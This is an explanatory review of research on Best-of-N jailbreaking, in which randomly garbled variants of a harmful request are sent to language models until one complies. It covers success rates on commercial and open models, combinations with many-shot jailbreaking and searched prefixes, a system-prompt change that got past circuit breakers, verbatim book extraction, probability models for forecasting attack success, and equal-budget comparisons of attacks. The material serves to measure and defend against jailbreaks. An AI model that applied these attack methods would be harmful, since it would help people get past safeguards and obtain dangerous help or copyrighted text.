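| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15% | 15% |

The six rates at temperature 1 average 29%, but the figure is about 20% in the paper's introduction and 32% in the caption of its reliability table, so the rates for individual models are a better guide than any of these summary figures. At temperature 0, most successful prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever when repeated. Some of those that hardly ever worked had presumably succeeded at first because of the small variations that remain in commercial systems even at that setting.

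Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not uncover wordings that reliably defeat the model. They hypothesize that the random changes make the replies more varied, which gives an attacker more chances of an unusual one. The experiments don't show what happens inside the model when a garbled prompt succeeds. A provider would gain little by blocking prompts that have already worked, because the program can produce endless new ones and nothing obvious sets the successful ones apart. Training a model on examples of garbled requests might do more, but Hughes and colleagues did not try it.

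### Harder requests and stronger defences

Some requests took many more attempts than others before the attack worked, and these were largely the same requests on every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by number of attempts and compared the rankings using a correlation coefficient, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Most pairs of models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeat runs on GPT-4o mini scored 0.78 and 0.86, so two different models often agreed almost as well as two runs on the same one. The number of attempts was much less predictable than the order, and for a single request it could vary by a factor of a hundred or more between runs and models.

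A success rate therefore depends heavily on how many difficult requests a test includes. It is also of little use for predicting how many attempts a particular request would take, since that request might succeed on the third attempt or not at all.

The ranking of requests differed for only one model, a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. This defence trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. The attack still succeeded on 52% of requests after 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for the ordinary Llama model.

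Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan, combined circuit breakers with other, undisclosed defences. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests after 6,000 attempts. The rate rose to 67% when Hughes and colleagues changed the system prompt so that the model would copy the request's odd spelling in its reply. In 90% of the flagged replies, the defence eventually interrupted the reply, but only after the model had given some harmful information, so the 67% depends heavily on counting partial answers. Unlike the standard attack, this version also required an attacker who could edit the system prompt and had a theory about how the defences worked.

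Combining Best-of-N with a second attack greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues added many-shot jailbreaking, which precedes each request with a long series of examples of an assistant complying with other harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, and Best-of-N alone needed 6,000 attempts to reach 74%. Together they reached 74% in 218 attempts, or 274 according to the paper's introduction. On GPT-4o, adding a prefix written by a second language model cut the number of attempts needed to reach 86% from 6,000 to 149.

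These combinations need fewer calls to the target model because they move work to an earlier stage. Hughes and colleagues collected the examples for Claude by running Best-of-N on other requests. They found the prefixes for GPT-4o and Gemini with a version of PAIR that rewrites a prefix in response to the target model's replies, which makes the prefix combination a search-based attack. But once someone has found a good prefix, other people can reuse it with no more skill than the basic attack requires.

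### Repetitions on newer models

Reasoning before answering seems to have slowed the attack without stopping it. Models that reason gave the first cause to doubt that the attack would keep working, since a model that works out what a garbled request means has another chance to refuse it. In the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Hughes and colleagues report that the attack also works on reasoning models like o1. Its success rate on o1-mini, from 2024, reached 69.2% after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini, though the o1-mini replies received only a quick check by hand.

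Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest repetition on a 2025 model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used the same kind of random changes and the same number of HarmBench requests, with 1,000 attempts per request. The success rate on GPT-4.1 mini was 92.6% according to one automated judge and 88.6% according to another. In the original experiment, GPT-4o mini reached 85% after the same number of attempts. Differences in judging could explain the gap, but there is no sign that the newer model is harder to break.

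The best evidence for live services concerns copyrighted books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial systems to continue the opening of a novel word for word. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, with the companies' own safeguards in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. For those two models, the researchers randomly changed the instruction and tried again, up to 10,000 times. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained an unbroken stretch of the true text covering at least 60% of the expected continuation, a test that leaves little room for a judge's opinion.

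For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first complied on attempt 258 and GPT-4.1 on attempt 5,179. When asked repeatedly to continue, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book almost word for word. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so getting past its initial refusal yielded only 4.0% of the book.

The result shows that thousands of garbled requests could get through to a live commercial service in 2025. It's weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because the counts come from one run on each system and companies may guard a novel less closely than instructions for a weapon. In Larsen's earlier repeated tests, refusals of copyright requests were far less stable than refusals of most other kinds of request.

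Tests from 2026 have mostly used open models, which researchers can run on their own computers. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on three 2024 models with no added defences. At least one attempt succeeded for 89% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, 92% to Qwen2.5 7B and 62% to Gemma 2 9B. Only 4.3% of the individual attempts on Gemma succeeded, so an average over single attempts can greatly understate the share of requests that repeated attempts will break.

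*Escaping Alignment* (2026) extends such tests to about 10,000 attempts on open models, enough to jailbreak most of a set of 400 prompts. It excludes leading commercial models because testing them would have taken too much computing power and broken the providers' terms of service. Franco tested Anthropic's 2026 models but did not include Best-of-N.

In the short runs by He and colleagues, scrambling succeeded on at most 12% of requests to GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they tried each request only 20 times. The success rate against Gemini 1.5 Pro was also fairly low after 100 attempts, at 11%, and then rose to 50% after 10,000. The rates for the newer models may level off much sooner, and providers may block an account long before it sends that many requests, but 20 attempts are too few to test either possibility.

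## Probability models of repeated attempts

Testing thousands of attempts per request is expensive, so researchers run about a hundred and use probability models to estimate the results of the rest. These models also show how a chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests on the first attempt can still comply if the user keeps trying.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that every attempt at a request has the same probability $p$ of success, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

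$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $N=90$, the chance that every attempt fails is $0.99^{90}\approx 0.405$, so the attacker has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 69 attempts to reach a 50% chance and 299 to reach 95%.

This formula holds for one request with a known $p$. A benchmark contains many requests, and their success rates can differ. If one request in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 1%, and ASR@N would stay at 1% after any number of attempts. Putting the average $p$ into the formula gives the highest ASR@N that any mix of requests with that average could reach. The more the requests differ in $p$, the further the true ASR@N falls below that value.

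The error can be very large. Zhang and colleagues also ran their test of 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each, on the 2024 model Gemma 2 9B behind different defences. With Llama Guard, a separate classifier that screens requests, 4.4% of attempts succeeded. If every request had a 4.4% chance of success on each attempt, about 99 of the 100 would have succeeded at least once. Only ten did, averaging about 44 successes per 100 attempts. With SAGE, a defence that makes the target model assess the request before answering it, only 0.2% of attempts succeeded, but those successes were spread over 12 requests. SAGE blocked far more individual attempts than Llama Guard but did no better against an attacker who could try each request 100 times.

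### Letting the probability vary

A more realistic model gives each request its own $p$, drawn from a distribution. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density is

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, many requests crowd close to $p=0$.

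A request with probability $p$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging this over all requests gives the share that remains unbroken:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

The expected success rate is therefore

$$\text{ASR@}N=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=49.5$, the mean is still 1%, but 90 attempts succeed on about 40% of requests instead of 60%. The table compares this case with two others that have the same mean: one where every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, and one where half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest can never succeed.

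| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(0.5, 49.5) | Half at 2%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93.0% | 50.0% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these three cases. Even after 90 attempts, the success rates in the last two columns are almost the same, although one will keep rising towards 100% and the other has nearly reached its limit.

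### Why the average follows a power law

Writing the Beta constants in terms of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions, shows what happens after many attempts:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The unbroken share shrinks as a power of $N$. With $\alpha=0.5$, quadrupling the number of attempts halves it. The approximation is accurate only when $N$ is large compared with $\beta$. In the example above, it is accurate at 10,000 attempts, but at 90 attempts it gives 26% instead of 40.5%. Feng and colleagues derive a correction for short runs, which replaces $N$ with $N+\beta+(\alpha-1)/2$ and recovers the 40.5%.

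The chance that any one request survives repeated attempts falls exponentially, but the average across requests falls more slowly, as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference using data from the original Best-of-N experiment. The easy requests break early, so requests with a tiny $p$ make up a growing share of those that remain, which slows the fall in the average. They prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears only if the density of requests near $p=0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The Beta distribution has this shape, with $b=\alpha$.

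Their explanation also covers an exception, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

Hughes and colleagues had found the pattern by fitting a curve to their results, without a model of why it arose. Their formula is

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}.$$

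When the success rate is close to 100%, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ almost equals the unbroken share, and the two formulas agree, with $b=\alpha$ and $a=\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)/\Gamma(\beta)$. The formulas diverge at lower success rates. At 50%, $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ is 0.69, while the unbroken share is 0.5. The fitted $b$ is therefore not a reliable estimate of $\alpha$ for a model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the attack only just reached 50%.

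### Forecasts from short tests

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a short run could predict a long one by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts on their set of 2024 models and extending the curve to 10,000. For text, the forecasts missed the measured success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. On the six commercial models, the rate rose by about 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so the forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change. For images and speech, where the runs ended at 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points.

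The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best. One reason is that the procedure assigned no chance of success to any request that failed in all of the first 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues tried giving each of these requests a small random probability instead, between the lowest rate they had observed and about one-thirtieth of that rate. For text, this reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it made the forecasts for the Gemini models too high, and for images the forecasts were too high by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the requests that never succeeded in the short test, and the test provides little information about those requests.

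Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution to fill this gap. Their method is called SABER, for Scaling-Aware Best-of-N Estimation of Risk. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a low $p$, but not necessarily of zero. The last step starts from the success rate measured at $n$ attempts and applies the power law to the share still unbroken:

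$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of requests were jailbroken within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the share not yet jailbroken would fall from 40% to about 13% after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate would be about 87%.

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They did this for 12 combinations of three attacks, two judges and two models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini from 2025. They used a random sample of 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^N$, was off by 12.04 points, largely because its prediction is zero for any request with no successes in the sample.

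The average makes both methods look slightly better than they are, because in some of the combinations almost every request had already broken, leaving little to predict. The attack that garbles spelling was a harder test. On GPT-4.1 mini, its success rate was 92.6% according to one judge, where SABER had forecast 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%. With the other judge, SABER's forecast was 6 points too low, its largest error. SABER underestimated success rates more often than it overestimated them, and underestimates are more dangerous for a developer. The test covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, and Feng and colleagues did not try the method on the most expensive commercial models.

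The fitted parameters help to explain why the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that uses a trained model to write suffixes had an $\alpha$ of 0.16 and a $\beta$ of 0.44, which imply a success rate of about 27% on the first attempt. Garbled spelling had an $\alpha$ of 0.37 and a $\beta$ of 2.14, which imply about 15%. But its higher $\alpha$ made its success rate climb faster. It overtook the suffix attack at 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000. (One passage in the paper associates a small $\alpha$ with fast growth, but the paper's own formula implies the opposite, as this example shows.)

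Feng and colleagues have released SABER as a Python package, which can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate. In one test, an attack using garbled spelling needed 484 attempts per request to reach a 95% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, and SABER predicted 466 from the first 200 attempts.

### Where the assumptions break down

Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, however small, so the success rate always approaches 100% in the end. Some requests may have no chance at all, perhaps because a filter blocks every version of them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests has $p=0$ and the rest follow a Beta distribution:

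$$\text{ASR@}N=(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right).$$

The success rate then levels off at $1-\pi$. It is hard to measure $\pi$ because a request that can't succeed looks the same as one that rarely does. A request that fails on 10,000 independent attempts could still have a success probability of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. The Beta distribution can also fit poorly in other ways. It passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, and the other three tended to have more requests that almost never or almost always worked than the distribution predicts.

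The models also assume that attempts at the same request are independent. Repeating one fixed prompt at temperature 0, as Zhang and colleagues did at first, breaks this assumption completely. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt has a similar effect, because resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. Providers can also react to earlier attempts. If one suspends an account after 50 suspicious requests, the forecast for 10,000 attempts no longer applies to that user.

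The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. A forecast fitted to those verdicts would predict a rising success rate even for a model that never gave harmful help. Long runs therefore need a much more accurate judge than single-attempt tests do.

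The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the requests, attack, target model and judge. A benchmark with more difficult requests would give different values for the same model, and a forecast from one benchmark may not hold for the requests that real users send.

### New variants or more replies

An attacker who garbles spelling can spend extra attempts in two ways, by making new variants of the request or by asking for more replies to a variant already made. *Escaping Alignment*, published in September 2026, proposes a model that separates the two. It borrows from the physics of glass, in which particles sit in traps of different depths and occasionally escape. For variant $a$ of request $b$, the probability that one reply is harmful is

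$$p_{b,a}=\min\left(1,\;e^{-c_b-h_{b,a}/T}\right).$$

Here $c_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the request and stays the same for every variant, $h_{b,a}$ is a second barrier that changes at random with each variant, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose the attacker makes $N$ variants and asks for $M$ replies to each. Let $s_b$ be the chance that a new variant of request $b$ fails on all of its $M$ replies, which is the average of $(1-p_{b,a})^M$ over variants. All $N$ variants then fail with probability $s_b^N$, and with $R$ requests in all, the success rate is

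$$1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{b=1}^{R}s_b^{N}.$$

The chance of success depends on how the attempts are divided between new variants and repeated tries of the same one. Suppose one variant in ten works half the time and the other nine never work, so a reply to a randomly chosen variant has a 5% chance of success. Trying ten new variants once each succeeds with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Trying a single variant ten times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a variant that never works. For a fixed number of replies, spreading them over new variants never lowers the chance of success.

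The most efficient number of replies per prompt variant can change if efficiency is measured in computing time. A model has to process each new prompt before it can reply, but it can reuse that work for further replies to the same prompt. According to calculations for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, about four replies per variant would be most efficient if processing a prompt took as much computing time as generating one reply. An attacker with a limited number of calls to a commercial service would gain nothing from reusing that work.

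The trap model's predictions also differ from the power law. The model implies that success probabilities across requests follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent describing the decline in the unbroken share should therefore keep rising as attempts accumulate. This happened on Qwen2.5-7B, where the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 variants to 0.89 at 3,000.

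When fitted to at most 100 variants and extended to 10,000, the trap model typically misestimated the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models, while the Beta model was wrong by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. These errors have little effect on the forecast success rate when few requests remain unbroken. If 2% are unbroken, an estimate 1.9 times the true share lowers the forecast from 98% to 96%. SABER can therefore be accurate to within a few percentage points even if its power law is wrong.

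Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of benchmarks. Once every request in a set except the hardest has broken, the curve depends only on that request, whose chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with more attempts. The change came sooner in smaller random subsets of the 400 requests, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the earlier result on Llama 3 8B, for which every request had broken.

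The evidence for the trap model comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the runs added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which outsiders can't do to a commercial service, and the check with garbled spelling covered only 100 requests on one model. The long-range results also depend on how responses are judged. When a person read a sample of the responses that the main judge had marked as successes on the 20 hardest requests, nearly all were false positives. With stricter judging, the trap model still forecast the share of requests left unbroken more accurately than the Beta model.

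### Refusal rates and large numbers of users

A developer can estimate the total number of harmful replies from the single-attempt refusal rate alone. The expected total is the number of attempts multiplied by the average $p$, the probability that an attempt gets a harmful reply, however much $p$ varies between requests. If a model refuses 99.9% of harmful test requests and users send a million harmful requests, the developer should expect about 1,000 harmful replies, provided the test requests resemble the real ones.

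The refusal rate also gives the chance that at least one of many unrelated requests succeeds. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write this chance as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces the harmful behaviour. Suppose that 90 users each send one request chosen at random from the Beta(0.5, 49.5) population above. The chance that at least one of them gets help is 60%, the same as if every request had a 1% chance. If one user instead makes all 90 attempts at a single random request, the chance is 40%.

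The refusal rate alone doesn't determine the second figure, which also depends on how successes are spread across requests. A success rate of 1% could come from a few requests that nearly always work, which a developer might find and fix, or from many that each work occasionally. In the latter case, persistent users could eventually get answers to most of those requests.

Small tests can also miss rare failures. If 1,000 independent attempts produce no harmful replies, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 harmful replies in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues tried to predict such failures by estimating the probability of a harmful answer to each test query and extrapolating from the ten highest estimates. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of their tests on misuse. Those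 tests used Claude models from 2024 and mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, so they indicate the rough size of a risk rather than a precise rate.

To measure how well a model resists repeated attempts, a developer must try each request more than once, but not necessarily thousands of times. Feng and colleagues simulated different ways to divide 10,000 attempts and got the steadiest estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Existing benchmarks are often too small for that. When only the 159 HarmBench requests are available, they recommend using all of them and making more attempts at each.

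## Comparisons of attacks at equal budgets

Success rates rise with the number of attempts, so two attacks should be compared at the same budget. In the comparison by He and colleagues, Best-of-N did better on average than most attacks that use a second language model, but the results differed greatly between target models. On GPT-4o, Best-of-N did worse than most of those attacks. Two of them were also tried on newer commercial models, where Best-of-N did much worse than both.

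### Why published success rates can't be ranked

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal budgets can produce a misleading ranking of attacks. Its main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. They reported a success rate of 31% for GCG, the gradient search, and 89% for their own method, which sends the request unchanged while varying the sampling settings.

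Their method drew eight replies with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 replies per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG drew only one reply, to its final prompt. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies have a 98% chance of including at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. A closer match would have tried 392 of the prompts that GCG produced during its 500 steps and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

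To test whether the sampling settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 replies for every combination of settings. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of them, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one reply, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough over many attempts.

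Repeating a request unchanged can work nearly as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts each, against a single reply to the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, the single reply succeeded on 31% of requests, the best jailbreak on 88%, and most of the others on less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and succeeded on 83%.

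The gap between 83% and 88% isn't reliable, because the two experiments used different judges. Many of the 160 requests were also mild, such as one for tips on dating apps, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous ones. The result does show that a comparison needs a control with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend plain repetition as the control, or Best-of-N as a stronger one.

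### Equal numbers of target calls

Fair-ASR, a protocol designed by He and colleagues, compares attacks at equal budgets. Each attack could call the target model up to 100 times per request and stopped at its first success. The main test used 200 HarmBench requests and five target models: GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from 2025. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the replies. The seven attacks that needed an attacker model all used Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024.

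Three other attacks each consisted of five or eight fixed templates. The researchers sent each template once, because the target models ran at temperature 0 and a second try would normally have produced the same reply. Each attack therefore used at most eight calls.

The ranking of attacks changed with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Comparing results from different budgets could make Best-of-N seem 35.5 points better (100 calls against TAP's five) or TAP seem 48 points better (100 calls against Best-of-N's five).

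The same happened in a second test with the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table gives average success rates over the five models. In the ReNeLLM attack, the attacker model rewrites the request and places it inside a task such as completing code.

| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
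| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

TAP did better than Best-of-N at small budgets, tied with it at 30 calls and did worse after that. Best-of-N beat PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure, at every budget in the table except five calls. ReNeLLM beat all three at every budget, so a well-designed rewriting attack can be far better than Best-of-N's random changes.

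Some fixed templates did well with very few calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, one code-style template succeeded on 62% of HarmBench requests at the first attempt, a rate that neither PAIR nor Best-of-N matched within ten calls. Other templates did poorly. Across the five models, eight templates that wrap the request in layers of fiction averaged only 24.1%, compared with 90.7% for the eight code-style templates and 88.5% for a set of five standard encodings.

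### Differences between target models

On HarmBench, Best-of-N had an average attack success rate of 81.3% after 100 calls without using an attacker model, compared with 70.3% for TAP and 98.7% for ReNeLLM. Best-of-N looks weaker in the results for individual models.

| Target model | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 96.0% | 91.5% | 79.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 93.0% | 94.5% | 74.5% | 99.5% |
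| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.5% | 85.0% | 78.5% | 98.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 92.0% | 58.0% | 41.0% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 71.0% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 97.0% |

Best-of-N leads TAP overall only because of its results on the two gpt-oss models. On the other three models, TAP averages 90.3% and Best-of-N 81.2%. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model in this test, five of the seven attacks that use an attacker model beat Best-of-N, TAP by more than 30 points.

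The gpt-oss models may be unusually hard for attacks that learn from replies. He et al. suggest that these models refuse in nearly the same words each time, which would give such attacks little to learn from. They offer this to explain the poor results of another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, but it could also apply to TAP and PAIR. Best-of-N ignores the content of refusals, so repetitive refusals would not hinder it.

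The attacker model also affects the comparison. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, an older model of similar size, AutoDAN's HarmBench average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while TAP's rose by 2.7 points and PAIR's by 4.6. They didn't try a much stronger attacker model, which someone attacking a commercial service in 2026 could easily use. Their results may therefore understate what search-based attacks can achieve with 100 calls.

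Small gaps in these averages mean little. The paper describes attacks without an attacker model as unchanged between the two sets of results, but the HarmBench average for Best-of-N, which is one of these attacks, is 81.3% in one set and 78.4% in the other. He and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by resampling the requests, and found that the ranges for some attacks overlapped. That estimate accounts for the choice of requests, but not for the variation from running an attack again or using another judge.

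The test on newer commercial models allowed only 20 calls to the target model. Averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReNeLLM succeeded on 35.3% of JailbreakBench requests, TAP on 35.0%, the code-style templates on 18.3% and Best-of-N on 7.0%. Random changes were therefore less effective than search on these models at this budget.

Part of the drop for Best-of-N comes from the new test's smaller budget and different judge. GPT-4o now scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Both tests included the gpt-oss models, so their results show how much these conditions mattered.

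| Target model and conditions | Best-of-N | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, 100 calls, Llama Guard 4 | 79% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 20 calls, GPT-4o | 33% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 calls, Llama Guard 4 | 74% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 20 calls, GPT-4o | 36% | 31% |

On gpt-oss-20b, the higher-scoring attack changed. The smaller budget explains some of that, since Best-of-N gains more than TAP from extra calls. But it can't explain why TAP scored slightly higher with 20 calls than with 100, because extra calls within a single run can only add successes. The change of judge, or chance differences between runs, must also have contributed. A test to separate these effects would have to apply both judges to the same replies.

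### A search that succeeded where direct requests failed

In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of search improving an attack. They appended a string of tokens to each of 50 AdvBench requests, replaced part of the string at random and asked the target model which of the two versions was more likely to get a compliant answer. They kept the version it chose and repeated the process. This required neither an attacker model nor access to the target model's internals.

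Before this search, none of the requests worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) or Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). With up to 200 queries per request, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using an average of 12.5 queries, and on 40% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, using an average of 79.3. On GPT-4.1 mini (2025), the success rate rose from 28% to 98%.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from the comparisons. The experiment had no control that spent the same 200 queries on random strings or unchanged requests. A control of that kind had reached 83% on Llama 2. The main runs also began with templates handwritten by other researchers for particular models. Even so, the success on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a failed direct request is weak evidence of safety against someone who keeps searching for a prompt that works.

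### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a code or a system. They measure this effort for language models by counting arithmetic operations. An attack has a 100% success rate after ten attempts whether the model complies on the first attempt or the tenth, although the second case takes about ten times the work.

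They compared eight ready-made templates, PAIR and GCG, with at most ten steps per request. The cost of one step is

$$c_{\text{template}}=2N_ML_{\text{gen}}+2N_JL_J,$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}}=c_{\text{template}}+2N_AL_A,$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}}=c_{\text{template}}+(128+3)\cdot 2N_ML_{\text{opt}}.$$

Here $N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of parameters in the target model, the judge and the attacker model. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's reply in tokens, $L_J$ and $L_A$ are the lengths of text that the judge and the attacker model process, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus the suffix that GCG tunes. The 128 is the number of trial runs in each GCG step, and the 3 is an allowance for calculating gradients.

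For a target with 7 billion parameters, a reply of 250 tokens takes about 3.5 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOPs). One GCG step on a 100-token prompt adds about 183 TFLOPs. GCG would therefore have to succeed in far fewer steps than the other attacks to be competitive.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the compute an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. They find the smallest step limit at which the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. At that limit, they count the operations used on each request until the attack succeeds or runs out of steps, and average the counts over all the requests. The table gives this average in TFLOPs for HarmBench requests.

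| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024) | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised training only (2024) | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the last stage | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
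| Qwen3-4B with safety training (2025) | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

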